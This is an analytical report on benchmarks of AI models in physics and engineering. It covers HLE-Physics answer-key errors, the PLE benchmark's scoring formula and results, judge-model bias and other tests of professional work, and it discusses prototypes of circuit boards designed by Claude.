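The same audit examined how many of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on HLE-Physics, the 202 text-only physics questions in HLE, were due to errors in the benchmark. The model averaged 47.3% on these questions. In a separate run, the researchers gave it up to five attempts at each question and collected the 98 that it never got right. For each of these, physicists reviewed the question, the reference answer and one of the model's answers. They attributed 86 of the failures to the benchmark, 4 to the grader and only 8 to the model.

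One question asks for a ratio involving the angles between four stars. The reference answer was −√2, although neither quantity in the ratio can be negative. The question's author derived the right formula but made an arithmetic error at the end. The model gave the correct answer, 2 − √2, and got no credit.

Graders can also reject a right answer because of how a model writes it. A question in another benchmark, PHYBench, asks for the tension in a rope around three balls. The model gave P ÷ (3√6), where P is the weight of a ball, and the reference answer was √6 × P ÷ 18. The two are equal, but the grader compared their form and gave zero. An engineering grader could make the same mistake with a current given in milliamperes instead of amperes, or with a cable schedule that lists the circuits in a different order.

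The researchers removed the 86 faulty questions from HLE-Physics and tested the model again on the other 116. Its average score rose to 78.7%, although the number of questions it answered correctly fell from about 96 to about 91. The score rose because the model had almost no chance of being marked right on the removed questions.

The corrected figure may be somewhat too high. Reviewers looked only at questions the model had failed, so a faulty question would have stayed in if the model's answer matched the benchmark's wrong one. They also saw a preliminary review by an AI, which may have influenced them. Two reviewers examined 84 of the 98 questions and disagreed on 24, which a third settled. Thirteen of the disagreements were about whether the failure came from the benchmark or the model. Even if all 13 came from the model, at least 77 of the 98 failures would still have come from the benchmark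 or its grader.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a larger review of HLE, found a smaller effect. It examined all 2,500 questions, confirmed 668, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The models tested gained 7 to 10 points on average, and 30 to 40 points on the questions that had faulty wording or answers. Faults in a benchmark explain a larger share of failures as models improve. These models were older than GPT-5.6 Sol and failed more of the sound questions, so faults probably explained a smaller share of their failures.

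### Audits of engineering benchmarks

No physical-engineering benchmark seems to have had a comparable audit. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (November 2026) lists earlier audits of general-knowledge questions, database queries, SWE-bench and tests of AI agents, but none of physical engineering.

Zhai and colleagues came closest, because HLE includes some engineering questions. Among the engineering questions that did not pass the first check, reviewers could confirm only about a quarter of the problem statements, and they marked most of the others as uncertain rather than wrong. Zhai and colleagues then limited their repairs to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where reviewers could settle the answers more reliably. Engineering questions often depend on conventions or unstated assumptions, so two competent reviewers may disagree without either being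 wrong.

It would be wrong to apply the 31-point rise in physics to an engineering score. PLE, for example, gives partial credit, so a model loses only part of a task's marks if one criterion is wrong, unless that criterion concerns a hard constraint. In the bond task, if the engineer who wrote the rubric had misread one quantity on the plans, a model with the right subtotal would still lose a criterion with a weight of 10, while a model that made the same misreading would gain it.

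AI can reduce the work of an audit. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes BenchGuard, a system that compares a task's instructions, reference program and grader and flags contradictions, which experts still have to confirm. Its makers developed it on two science benchmarks. It might catch a rubric that contradicts the request, but a misread drawing would be harder to detect.

Auditing PLE's 29 public tasks would cost about $92,000 at the rate engineers were paid to check the agents' tasks. It might cost less, because that rate also covered making the tasks harder. Engineers could copy the procedure that physicists used to check CritPt. Each reviewer outlined a solution before looking at any existing answer, then checked the question, the calculations and the final result. For a design task, the reviewer should also submit a different but acceptable design to see whether the grader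 passes it.

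## Testing complete engineering assignments

The most thorough test of complete assignments in physical engineering is Physical-Engineering's Last Exam (PLE), which a team at Google published in October 2026. Two broader tests of professional work, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, also include some engineering jobs and compare AI directly with people.

### What the agent receives

PLE has 30 mechanical tasks, 27 electrical, 18 civil and 10 structural. In one mechanical task, the agent chooses the cooling towers, pumps and pipes with the lowest total cost over 25 years. In one structural task, it sizes a roof's steel deck and joists to carry drifting snow. The project folders average 61 files and hold as many as 207. The agent must work out which documents apply before it calculates anything.

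Most of the 44 tasks that engineers wrote themselves require a single document, usually a Word report. The 41 tasks that AI agents helped to build require an average of 4.9 files, such as schedules, calculation workbooks, drawings and 3D models. Claude Opus 5.5, in the Claude Code harness, took an average of 97 minutes on these tasks and 31 minutes on the engineers' tasks.

One of the larger tasks is to plan the overhead services of an equipment hall with 128 cabinets. The agent gets eight files, including floor plans, equipment schedules, design codes and a 3D model in which the cabinets are in place but the ceiling space is empty. It then has to:

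1. read positions from the plans, sizes from the schedules and heights from a section drawing, and resolve any conflicts between them;
2. route cable trays, busways (enclosed metal bars that carry heavy currents), chilled-water pipes and fire sprinklers so that they serve every row of cabinets and every cooling unit;
3. keep the routes clear of the cabinets, the columns and one another, with the clearances that the sprinkler and electrical codes require;
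4. make the routes as short as is practical, and deliver the result as a 3D model.

A program then checks the model for clashes and measures the routes.

Each system is manageable alone, but a change to one can spoil another. *91% ≈ 0%？* (郑, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, gives the example of an agent that moves a cable tray to avoid a clash. This makes the cable longer, so the earlier voltage-drop calculation may no longer hold. Suppose an 80-metre feeder loses 13.8 volts, within the 14.4-volt limit in the laboratory example. A five-metre detour raises the loss to about 14.7 volts, which is over the limit. A thicker cable would solve that problem but might not fit in the tray. An agent could do every calculation correctly once and still deliver a faulty design if it didn't repeat the ones affected by later changes.

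### How PLE scores the work

For each of the 44 tasks that engineers wrote, a judge model, Claude Opus 5.5, reads the finished file and decides whether it meets each criterion in a rubric. The rubrics have about 21 criteria per task. The score is the weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight. In the task about the bond estimate, for example, the corrected subtotal has a weight of 10. If the other criteria had a total weight of 30, a memo whose only fault was the wrong subtotal would score 75%, although the manager could not safely sign it.

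For 37 of the other tasks, Han and colleagues combine compliance and design quality in one formula:

s = 0.4p + 0.6GO′

- **p** is the share of all constraints that the design meets. The average task has about 30. Hard constraints concern safety and feasibility, while soft ones cover matters such as documentation. The agent must also list the requirements it applied, with the clause and value for each, and the grader checks the list against the project's documents.
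- **G** is a gate. It is 1 if the design meets every hard constraint and 0 if it breaks even one.
- **O′** measures the quality of the design, from 0 to 1. In many engineering jobs, quality here means low cost.

To calculate O′ for a task that asks for the cheapest compliant design, the grader needs two reference costs. The lower bound is a cost that no compliant design can beat. The naive cost is that of a design that meets all the constraints but that nobody has tried to make cheaper. The grader first calculates O, which is the lower bound divided by the cost of the agent's design. It then rescales the result so that the naive design gets 0 and a design at the lower bound gets 1:

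O′ = (O − O of the naive design) ÷ (1 − O of the naive design)

Any result below 0 counts as 0.

Suppose the lower bound is 100, the naive design costs 140 and the agent's design costs 115. O is then 0.8696 for the agent's design (100 ÷ 115) and 0.7143 for the naive one (100 ÷ 140). O′ is (0.8696 − 0.7143) ÷ (1 − 0.7143), or about 0.5435. If the agent's design meets every constraint, its score is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5435, or about 0.73.

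Now suppose another design meets 91% of the constraints but breaks a hard one. G is 0, so the score is 0.4 × 0.91, or about 0.36, however cheap the design is. With the same reference costs, the formula gives these scores:

| Design | Cost | Constraints met | Every hard constraint met | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest possible | 100 | 100% | Yes | 1.00 |
| Good | 115 | 100% | Yes | 0.73 |
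| Good, but misses 1 soft constraint in 30 | 115 | 97% | Yes | 0.71 |
| Naive | 140 | 100% | Yes | 0.40 |
| Compliant but very expensive | 170 | 100% | Yes | 0.40 |
| Cheap, but breaks 1 hard constraint in 30 | 105 | 97% | No | 0.39 |
| Cheap, but misses 9% of constraints, including a hard one | 105 | 91% | No | 0.36 |

The gate works as intended at the top of the scale, because an agent can't earn marks for cost by leaving out something that safety requires. The score is much less informative near 0.4. A safe but ordinary design gets 0.40 and an unsafe one can get 0.39, yet a client could build the first and would have to reject the second. A buyer therefore needs to see the share of designs that passed the gate as well as the average score.

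The formula also penalises extra capacity. The 25% to 40% spare space that designers leave in panelboards near laboratories costs money, so it would lower O′ unless the task's constraints required it. The score therefore suits a brief that asks for the cheapest compliant design, but it is a poor measure of a design meant to allow for future growth.

When a deliverable contains several separately scored items, the task's score is their average. Three good items at 0.73 and one unsafe item at 0.36 would average 0.64, although a reviewer would probably return the whole package.

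Four tasks have their own scoring rules. In the two equipment-hall tasks, an agent scores zero if its model contains a hard clash or leaves a row of cabinets unserved. In the two site-layout tasks, an infeasible plan can still earn up to 50%.

### Results for 14 models

Han and colleagues ran 14 models in seven public harnesses, with two exceptions. GPT-6 Astra ran only in OpenAI's Codex, and Grok 4.7 only in its developer's own harness, Grok Build. Each combination of model and harness attempted every task three times, at the model's highest reasoning setting, with no internet access and a limit of six hours per attempt. The best result for each of the leading models was:

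| Model | Best harness | Mean score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 50.6% | $17.18 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 48.3% | $9.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Antigravity | 45.2% | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Code | 43.2% | $8.21 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Antigravity | 42.6% | |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 34.9% | |
| Grok 4.7 | Grok Build | 32.0% | |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Claude Code | 28.2% | $2.55 |
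| GLM 5.2 | Codex | 25.3% | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hermes | 14.2% | |

The other four models scored below 7%. Interpreting Claude Opus 5's position requires some caution, because the benchmark's makers kept redesigning the 41 agent-built tasks until that model did badly on them.

Scores varied widely between tasks around the average of 50.6%. In Claude Code, Opus 5.5 scored above 90% on seven tasks and zero in every attempt on two, with a median task score of 43.5%. Even with the best harness for each task, it would score below 50% on 35 of the 85. The model's difficulties therefore come mostly from the tasks rather than from an unsuitable harness.

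Higher spending did not reliably produce better results. Opus 5.5 cost $35.15 per task in Codex and scored 49.3%, slightly less than it scored in Claude Code at half the price. The eight most expensive combinations of model and harness cost between $27 and $54 per task, and all scored below 50%. Some models are also sensitive to the harness. Gemini 4 Argon scored 43.2% in Claude Code but 31.1% in OpenHands. Opus 5.5, by contrast, did almost as well in OpenHands as in its best harness. A firm that changes models should therefore test the new one in the harness it plans to use.

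At $17.18 per attempt, a buyer could repeat the main test, with three attempts at each of the 85 tasks, for about $4,400. Using only the 29 tasks chosen for public release would reduce the cost to about $1,500. Neither figure includes the judge model or software setup.

### Why 91% of constraints is not enough

In the agent-built tasks, the designs that Opus 5.5 produced in Claude Code met an average of 91% of their constraints, but only 41.3% of the items it delivered met every hard constraint. The second figure can be much lower because a usable item has to meet all its hard constraints. If an item had nine hard constraints and the agent met each one 91% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all nine only 43% of the time.

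Real constraints affect one another, so correcting one failure can cause another, which can make the last few failures hard to remove. 郑 describes a cooling system in which an agent chooses narrower pipes to save money. Narrower pipes resist the flow more, so the system may need a stronger pump, and the actual flow determines how much heat the system can remove.

Most of Opus 5.5's marks on the agent-built tasks came from meeting constraints. Under the formula, meeting 91% of them is worth 0.4 × 91, or about 36 points. The model averaged 48.0%, so the other 12 or so points came from the quality of designs that had passed the gate. This split is approximate because Han and colleagues average the constraints over items and the scores over tasks, and four of the tasks use other rules.

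By the same rough arithmetic, the average score would have risen from 48% to about 61% if every item that passed the gate had also been as cheap as possible, and to about 65% if every item had passed with the same average quality as those that did. An agent could therefore gain at least as much by checking its work more carefully against the hard constraints as by getting better at cutting costs.

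For an engineering firm, the cost of checking matters more than the price of running the model. Out of 100 items like these, about 59 would break a hard constraint, and the firm wouldn't know which, so an engineer would have to check all 100. If the engineer's time costs $100 an hour, ten minutes of checking costs about as much as the model's attempt at a task.

### Whether the leading model is really ahead

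Opus 5.5 finished 2.3 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra, but another 85 tasks of the same kind could easily move a model's average by more than that. The usual measure of how much an average depends on the choice of tasks is the standard error. It equals the standard deviation of the task scores divided by the square root of the number of tasks. If the standard deviation is 30 points, a reasonable assumption for scores that range from zero to over 90%, the standard error is 30 ÷ √85, or about 3.3 points.

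The averages vary much less when a model repeats the same tasks. Opus 5.5 scored 52.0%, 49.3% and 50.6% in its three runs in Claude Code. The result is therefore repeatable on PLE's tasks, but that doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how the model would do on different engineering work.

If the two models' results are treated as independent, the gap has a standard error of √2 × 3.3, or about 4.6 points, twice the gap. But both models did the same tasks, so a paired comparison is fairer. It subtracts one model's score from the other's on each task and measures how much the 85 differences vary, so a task that is hard for both models has little effect. If the differences had a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error would be 2.2 points, still almost as large as the gap. The standard deviation would have to be below about 11 points for the gap to reach twice its standard error, a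 common threshold for taking a difference seriously.

Chance variation between attempts would account for much of that allowance. A task's best and worst attempts differ by 15.4 points on average, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 9 points for a single attempt. If each model's score on a task is the average of three attempts, the difference between two models' scores has a standard deviation of about 7 points from chance alone, even if the models are equally good at everything. Han and colleagues' tables give averages rather than both models' scores on each task, so the paired comparison remains to be done.

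A simpler reason to doubt the gap is that Opus 5.5's 50.6% is the best of its results in seven harnesses, whereas GPT-6 Astra ran in only one. In Codex, where both models ran, Opus 5.5 scored 49.3% and GPT-6 Astra 48.3%. Opus 5.5 averaged 48.8% across all seven harnesses. A buyer can reasonably treat the two as equal on this test and choose on cost, which is clearly lower for GPT-6 Astra.

Some leaderboards show this kind of uncertainty. Mercor, which recruited PLE's engineers, also runs APEX-Agents, a test of work in banking, consulting and law. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5%, plus or minus 4.7 points, and Opus 5.5 at 73.5%, plus or minus 4.9, so their order is uncertain.

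The scores for each discipline come from fewer tasks and are less certain still. The table gives the results for Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, with standard errors that again assume a spread of 30 points:

| Discipline | Tasks | Mean score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil | 18 | 69.9% | 7.1 points |
| Electrical | 27 | 50.7% | 5.8 points |
| Structural | 10 | 46.6% | 9.5 points |
| Mechanical | 30 | 40.5% | 5.5 points |

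The difference between civil and mechanical tasks is too large to be due to chance alone, but it doesn't show that AI is better at civil engineering in general, because the types of task also differ. Agents built all ten structural tasks, and agent-built tasks were harder than the engineers' own in every harness. The six-point gap between structural and mechanical work is well within the margin of error.

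### The judge model's bias

Opus 5.5 marks every model's work against the rubric, including its own. To test how much this matters, Han and colleagues had other judges re-mark 1,159 pieces of work by Opus 5.5. When Opus 5.5 marked the same work a second time, it repeated 98.7% of its verdicts on individual criteria. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 4 Argon each agreed with about 96% of the verdicts in that second marking.

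The other two judges scored Opus 5.5's re-marked work 3.3 and 1.3 points higher than Opus 5.5 did. Opus 5.5 could still be biased towards its own work if it marked its rivals even more strictly. Comparing how a change of judge affects two competing models gives better evidence. On the 44 rubric tasks, replacing Opus 5.5 with Gemini 4 Argon as judge raised Argon's score by 3.6 points and Opus 5.5's by 1.3. The 2.3-point difference combines any bias each judge has towards its own work, so it doesn't show which judge is more biased.

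A shift of 2.3 points on 44 of the 85 tasks changes the overall score by about 1.2 points. That has little effect on the seven-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Argon, but if GPT-6 Astra loses as much as Argon does when Opus 5.5 is the judge, the marking accounts for about half of GPT-6 Astra's deficit. For a buyer's own test, a judge from a company with no model in the comparison would be a better choice.

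### Private tasks and newer models

PLE scores can refer to all 85 tasks or to the 56 that Han and colleagues are keeping private. 郑 reports that Opus 5.5 scored 48.3% in Claude Code on the private tasks, compared with 50.6% on the full set. GPT-6 Astra also scored 48.3%, but on the full set, so the matching scores do not mean that the models tied.

The two scores for Opus 5.5 imply an average of about 55% on the 29 tasks chosen for release. Those tasks seem to have been somewhat easier for this model, but the difference of nearly seven points is only about one standard error with samples of 29 and 56. Contamination is unlikely to explain the difference, because the trials took place before the tasks were due for release. It could affect later models' scores, so the private score will be safer for tracking progress.

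PLE now has a leaderboard on the Hub, a website where the company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. *Evaluating agents on the Hub* (Rogge, 2026) describes running six open models on PLE, including Tencent's Hy4 and Thinking Machines' Inkling-2-Mini, entirely on Hugging Face's computers. Open models particularly interest engineering firms because a firm can run them on its own computers and keep a client's drawings in-house. A new leaderboard entry may not be comparable with the October results if a different judge marked it.

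Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) now ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on a general index of AI ability. Neither was among the 14 models that Han and colleagues tested in the October trials, so the 50.6% figure is a result for the models of early autumn 2026 and not a limit on what AI can do.

### GDPval's engineering jobs

*GDPval* (2025), by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, tests a much wider range of office work. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks from their own work and completed them. For each task, another expert in the same occupation compares the model's file with the professional's, without knowing which is which, and decides whether one is better.

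Two of the occupations, mechanical and industrial engineer, are in physical engineering, and each has 30 tasks. In one published task, a manufacturing engineer must design a fixture that lets one worker instead of two reel a heavy cable on and off a mining truck. The engineer submits a PDF with pictures of the 3D design but doesn't have to submit the 3D file. An expert can judge from the PDF whether the idea is sensible and well presented, but the pictures might not show a hidden fault, such as the groove that weakened the bracket in the earlier CAD example.

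Experts comparing designs can notice a serious fault or a clever solution that a rubric doesn't list. Comparison also allows for several good answers. But it measures only which design the experts prefer, so a design can win because its competitor is weak, even if both break a safety code.

In the original trials, experts rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Both figures are averages over all 44 occupations, so they aren't results for engineering. A score for mechanical engineers alone would cover only 30 tasks, which would give it a standard error of about nine points.

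Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* includes its own variant of GDPval, called GDPval-AA, which had reached version 2.1 by late 2026. Its results and OpenAI's win rates come from separate evaluations, so a buyer shouldn't use one as a baseline for the other.

### CAD and architecture in the Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 freelance projects that people had already completed for pay, taking about 29 hours each on average. Roughly a fifth involve CAD or architecture. In one, the client supplies a PDF design for a home made from shipping containers and asks for architectural plans and a 3D model.

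Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The main score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. This is stricter than partial credit because a project with one unacceptable part counts as a failure. But a client's approval doesn't show that a container home is structurally sound or meets a building code.

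Scores have risen quickly. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported a score of 41.3% for that model at a high effort setting, and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. It is a coincidence that 41.3% of PLE items also passed every hard constraint.

Most of the projects are in fields such as video, audio, graphic design and games, so a model's overall score is weak evidence of its ability in CAD. A model that failed every CAD and architecture project could still reach 41.3% by succeeding on just over half of the others. Still, Fable 5.2's score is nearly double Opus 5.5's on long projects with finished files, so the best PLE score will probably also rise above 50.6%.

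### Comparison with human engineers

Human engineers helped make the PLE tasks, but Han and colleagues report no scores for engineers completing them.

A competent engineer might well score far below 100%. Full marks on a design task require a cost equal to the lower bound, which may be lower than any real design can reach. An engineer who delivered a safe design at an ordinary cost would score between 0.40 and 0.73 in the example above. The engineer might also fail soft constraints by using a different convention from the grader's. A client would most want to know how often the engineer's design meets every hard constraint, because that rate could be compared directly with the AI's 41.3%.

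In GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, the AI has to match work that a professional or freelancer produced for each task, but no second person is tested against that work. Two good engineers often produce different designs, and an evaluator may prefer either. In METR's study of software patches, maintainers accepted only 68% of human fixes that their projects had already merged. If something similar is true of engineering, an AI that matched the reference work 68% of the time might already be as good as another professional.

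A buyer could get a human baseline for PLE by paying two engineers to complete ten of the public tasks each, with the same files and six-hour limit and no access to the grader. Ten tasks would give a standard error of about nine points, which is too imprecise to rank two engineers but precise enough to tell whether a typical engineer scores nearer to 50% or 90%.

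## Testing designs by building them

Agents submit files for PLE's tests, and nobody builds the designs. Building a design costs more and takes longer than checking a file, but it can expose faults that graders don't check for. Electronics is a convenient field for trying this, because a factory can make and deliver a small circuit board in about a week.

### Faults that a check on screen can miss

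On-screen checks catch many faults in a circuit board's design before the board is built. Once the design has passed the software's checks on connections and spacing, a reviewer can look for subtler mistakes. Diode Computers, a Brooklyn company that designs and makes circuit boards, has an AI reviewer that looks for problems such as floating pins, which are inputs connected to nothing. In one practice project, it reported 24 faults and rated 18 of them critical.

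Other problems depend on the physical parts. For example, a small speakerphone might have a USB-C socket in the side of its case, with 0.4 mm of clearance around it (the figures here are illustrative). The printed case may be off by 0.3 mm, the edge of the board by 0.2 mm and the position of the socket by 0.1 mm. These errors partly cancel out, and typically combine to √(0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²), or about 0.37 mm, so most copies fit. If all three errors go the same way, they add up to 0.6 mm and the socket hits the case. The design on screen doesn't show this problem, because every part there has its exact intended size.

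Parts also go out of stock, so a parts list can match the drawings exactly and still include a component that nobody can buy. A substitute with the same electrical rating may be taller or have its pins in a different order. The December issue of Printed Circuit Design & Fab/Circuits Assembly (2026), a trade magazine, has a column on protecting designs against shortages and an article on what a clean check of the assembly files does and doesn't prove.

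Heat is easy to calculate, but the assumptions behind the calculation are easy to get wrong. Suppose the speakerphone takes 5 volts from its cable, and a regulator reduces this to 3.3 volts for the chips. At half an ampere, the regulator gives off (5 − 3.3) × 0.5 = 0.85 watts of heat. A designer who assumes a 25 °C room and a rise of 60 °C per watt expects the regulator to reach 76 °C. But the air inside a closed case might be at 45 °C, and with little copper nearby to carry heat away, the rise might be 100 °C per watt. The regulator would then reach 130 °C, and many chips have a limit of 125 °C. A simulation would show this only if someone had entered the right assumptions.

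Interference is harder to predict than spacing errors. A spacing check measures the distance between two tracks but not the radio noise they give off. In a speakerphone, bursts from the Bluetooth antenna could leak into the microphone wiring and cause a buzz. An engineer who suspects this can simulate it, but a prototype would reveal the buzz even if nobody had suspected it. Before they turned to circuit boards, Diode Computers' founders were surprised when their chip worked at the first attempt but the board then failed.

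### The speakerphone, the hub and the virtual pet

In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had designed a speakerphone, a voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet. Diode's engineers built all three, and the prototypes worked without any fixes to their circuitry.

Each device began with a short request. According to *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2 built 3 devices on Higgs Field* (Rhodes, 2026), the speakerphone request was for a puck with microphones, a speaker and Bluetooth that plugs into a computer by USB-C. (The work did not involve the Higgs field of particle physics.) The antenna had to be part of the circuit board. Claude wrote the specification, drew the schematic, placed the components and routed the copper tracks. It also designed a case for 3D printing, wrote the firmware (the software inside the device) and listed the parts to buy. Human engineers assembled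 the prototypes and ran the firmware, following Claude's directions.

Claude itself made most of the corrections that are described in detail, before anyone made a board. On the speakerphone, it ran short of room for the tracks and moved some signals to other pins of the chip, as EconoTimes' *Diode Computers Builds Three Devices From Claude Fable 5.2 Designs* (2026) describes. On the hub, it redrew tracks that crossed. It routed the USB and Ethernet connections first, one pair of tracks at a time, because fast signals are the most sensitive to the length and spacing of their tracks.

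Earlier Claude models often failed at this stage. They put supporting parts too far from their chips and sometimes turned connectors the wrong way, so a connector could be wired correctly but face the inside of the case.

The phrase "without any fixes to their circuitry" doesn't rule out changes to the firmware or the case, or corrections Claude made on screen. Experienced assemblers may also repair a poor solder joint without thinking of it as a fix. Neither Rhodes nor EconoTimes reports how many devices Claude attempted or how many boards Diode made, so we can't calculate a success rate from the three successes.

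The speakerphone had worked through weeks of use, but Anthropic says it doesn't know how the devices will hold up over a longer period or whether they would pass commercial certification. Certification matters for a product with a radio because a device that works perfectly for its owner can still interfere with other people's devices.

### The circuit work of 2025

The two companies' first project was much more limited. A chip needs supporting parts, such as capacitors that steady its power supply, and the manufacturer explains them in a datasheet that can run to hundreds of pages. Engineers turn the datasheet into a reference design, a small circuit they can reuse in any product that needs the chip.

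Diode writes its circuits in Zener, a programming language based on a subset of Python, so a model that knows Python already knows much of the grammar. Ur Rehman, of Diode, describes how Claude produced the designs:

1. Claude received a chip's datasheet and a few good examples in Zener.
2. It drafted a circuit that could be set up for the chip's various uses.
3. Diode's software checked the draft, and serious problems went back to Claude for correction.
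4. An engineer reviewed the result.

This produced about 250 reference designs in two weeks. Diode can also attach simulations to a circuit. For example, when Claude proposes a filter, it gets back the range of frequencies the filter lets through. Engineers still sign off on every design.

To measure its progress, Anthropic asked electrical engineers to choose between designs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and designs by earlier versions of Claude. They preferred Sonnet 4.5's in about 8 of 10 cases, according to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers. The test did not compare Claude with human engineers. The strength of this evidence also depends on the number of comparisons. With only ten, two equally good models would produce a split of 8 to 2 or wider about one time in nine.

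Preferring one circuit to another also doesn't show that either works. An engineer could reasonably prefer the tidier of two designs that both lack the same essential resistor. The 2026 prototypes had to power up and work as intended. This was a harder test but a much smaller one, with only three devices.

### Builds by other people

*Eurorack wavetable polysynth designed by Claude Fable 5.2* (Svensson, 2026) describes a musician's project that offers a check from outside the two companies. Svensson asked Claude to design a synthesizer module for Eurorack, a standard frame that musicians fill with modules of their choice. Svensson had wanted to buy a similar module, but it was always out of stock. The request was for a module with a display, a filter and reverb, in a panel about 6 cm wide, using parts that a factory could obtain.

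Claude's work took about 30 minutes, including the software and some pictures of the finished module. Svensson then ordered components from four suppliers and measured them, because their documentation was incomplete. The measurements led to a small revision of the board before it went to the factory. The boards arrived about a week later, and Svensson soldered on the parts using a guide that Claude had written. One resistor blew during an early test because Svensson's meter was on the wrong setting. The module worked once Svensson had loaded the software.

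The whole project cost about $200. Svensson had set aside a weekend for repairs and didn't need it. Svensson's earlier, simpler boards had taken several evenings each, partly because the design software was hard to learn.

This is good evidence that someone outside Anthropic can get a working device from Fable 5.2, and the design files are public, so anyone can check by building another. It is weaker evidence about difficult electronics, because a ready-made computer module, the Daisy Seed3, performs most of the device's functions, and the board mainly connects it to power, controls and sound outputs. The knobs are also so close together that Svensson calls the ergonomics terrible, a problem no electrical test would have found. The spacing doesn't matter to an owner who plans to set the controls once and leave them, but a performer might reject the device.

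Some projects need more human correction on screen, before the board is built. In *Vibe-Coding a PCB*, atomic14 had Claude design a small board, and the first version contained all the components but no connections between them. Claude fixed that when told, but it had also left out a capacitor in the circuit that delays the chip's start until the power is steady. atomic14 also replaced a 330-ohm resistor with a 10,000-ohm one. The delay in such a circuit is roughly the resistance times the capacitance. With a 1-microfarad capacitor, 10,000 ohms gives 10 milliseconds and 330 ohms gives a third of a millisecond. A board with too short a delay might start on most days and fail on others, so one successful test wouldn't show that it starts reliably.

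AI that isn't a language model can also lay out circuit boards. 3DTested describes a Linux computer with 843 components on two boards, laid out by software from the company Quilter. The software learned by optimising layouts against the laws of physics, without training on boards designed by people. The project took a week and under 40 hours of human work, and the computer started at the first attempt. The computer is far more complicated than a synthesizer module, but the AI did only the layout, so the result doesn't show that AI can design a device from a short request.

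### Mechanical parts and chips

A printed clock case is a modest test of mechanical design because it has to fit its contents but carries almost no load. Scheffers (2026), in *Ever Seen Claude Use Fusion 360?*, describes how Lee Hutchinson, the owner of a digital clock, connected language models to the CAD program Fusion and had them design the clock's case. A Qwen model nearly completed one request and made mistakes on another, and Claude models then finished the job.

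A part that holds something up needs a load test. The correct version of the aluminium bracket from the CAD example has a calculated stress of 100 megapascals under its 300-newton load, and the metal begins to bend permanently at 250 megapascals. The bracket should therefore carry up to 750 newtons, or about 76 kg. The version with the hidden groove should begin to bend permanently at about 188 newtons, or 19 kg. A tester can hang increasing weights from the pin, remove each one and check whether the arm springs back. On a real wall, the test would also show whether the bolts give way first.

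Chips are much slower and more expensive to make than circuit boards, so physical evidence is harder to obtain. The Information's *Anthropic Touts Claude’s Chip Design Skills to IPO Investors* reports that Anthropic is finding out how much its models can help it design its own AI chips. A company about to sell shares has an obvious reason to present its best examples. More convincing evidence would be a manufactured chip with its measured speed and power use, a record of which parts Claude designed, and the figures human engineers had achieved for the same parts.

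### Demonstrations and measurements

A demonstration shows that something can be done, but estimating how often it works requires a known number of attempts and a count of the failures. Three successes in three attempts are compatible with a wide range of success rates. A model whose designs worked only 37% of the time would still succeed on all three about 5% of the time. The successes are even weaker evidence of the rate if the people involved choose which results to publish.

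A trial in biology recorded failures as well as successes, so its success rate can be calculated. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that two Claude models designed binders, small proteins that latch on to a chosen target, for 15 targets. They succeeded on 14, which is compatible with a true success rate between about 70% and 99%. Between 22% and 35% of the individual designs worked, compared with the 10% to 15% that Anthropic considers typical of the field. This comparison is loose because other teams may have worked on harder targets. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* adds that two outside firms made and tested the proteins.

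The published accounts of the builds and the 2025 circuit work contain much less of this information:

| Work | Number of attempts | Comparison with people | Failures | Longest use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three devices | Not given | None given | None in the circuitry of the three | Weeks |
| Circuits of 2025 | Not given | None; engineers compared AI designs with one another | Preferences only | Not a test of built devices |
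| Synthesizer | One | Svensson's memory of simpler boards | One revision before manufacture | First tests |
| Linux computer | One | None given | None at first start | First start |
| Protein binders | 15 targets | Typical rate in the field | One target, and most individual designs | Laboratory test |

Electronics has measurements, but they come from tests of design work on a computer. EconoTimes reports that Fable 5.2 scored 69% on PCB Gym, an internal test of placing components and routing tracks, against 25% for the older Fable 5. On EEBench, a test of electrical engineering agents, Posch reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 69.3%, plus or minus 10 points, and that Claude Opus 5 scored about the same. The developers of atopile, a circuit design tool meant for AI agents, run EEBench, so they have an interest in agents doing well. The two scores near 69% come from different tests and can't be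 compared. Neither measures the share of designs that would work when built, and the three devices aren't enough to work it out either.

### How to run a trial

A firm that wants to know whether an AI can design its circuit boards could combine the two kinds of evidence. The trial would go in this order:

1. Write the briefs before running any model, with a measurable limit for each requirement, such as a maximum temperature. Lodge the list with an outsider, so that nobody can quietly drop a brief that goes badly.
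2. Fix the conditions. The AI gets one final submission per brief, a set budget and the same design software each time. Keep a record of every human hint.
3. Give the same briefs to engineers who do this work for a living, with the same software and access to the same ready-made modules.
4. Have an independent reviewer look for dangers such as an unprotected battery. A dangerous design counts as a failure, and nobody builds it. Record other faults but leave them in.
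5. Remove the designers' names and send all the files to one factory. Order several copies of each board. A fault in every copy points to the design, while a fault in one copy points to manufacture or assembly.
6. Have technicians assemble the boards without knowing who designed them. They should write down every question, substitute part and repair.
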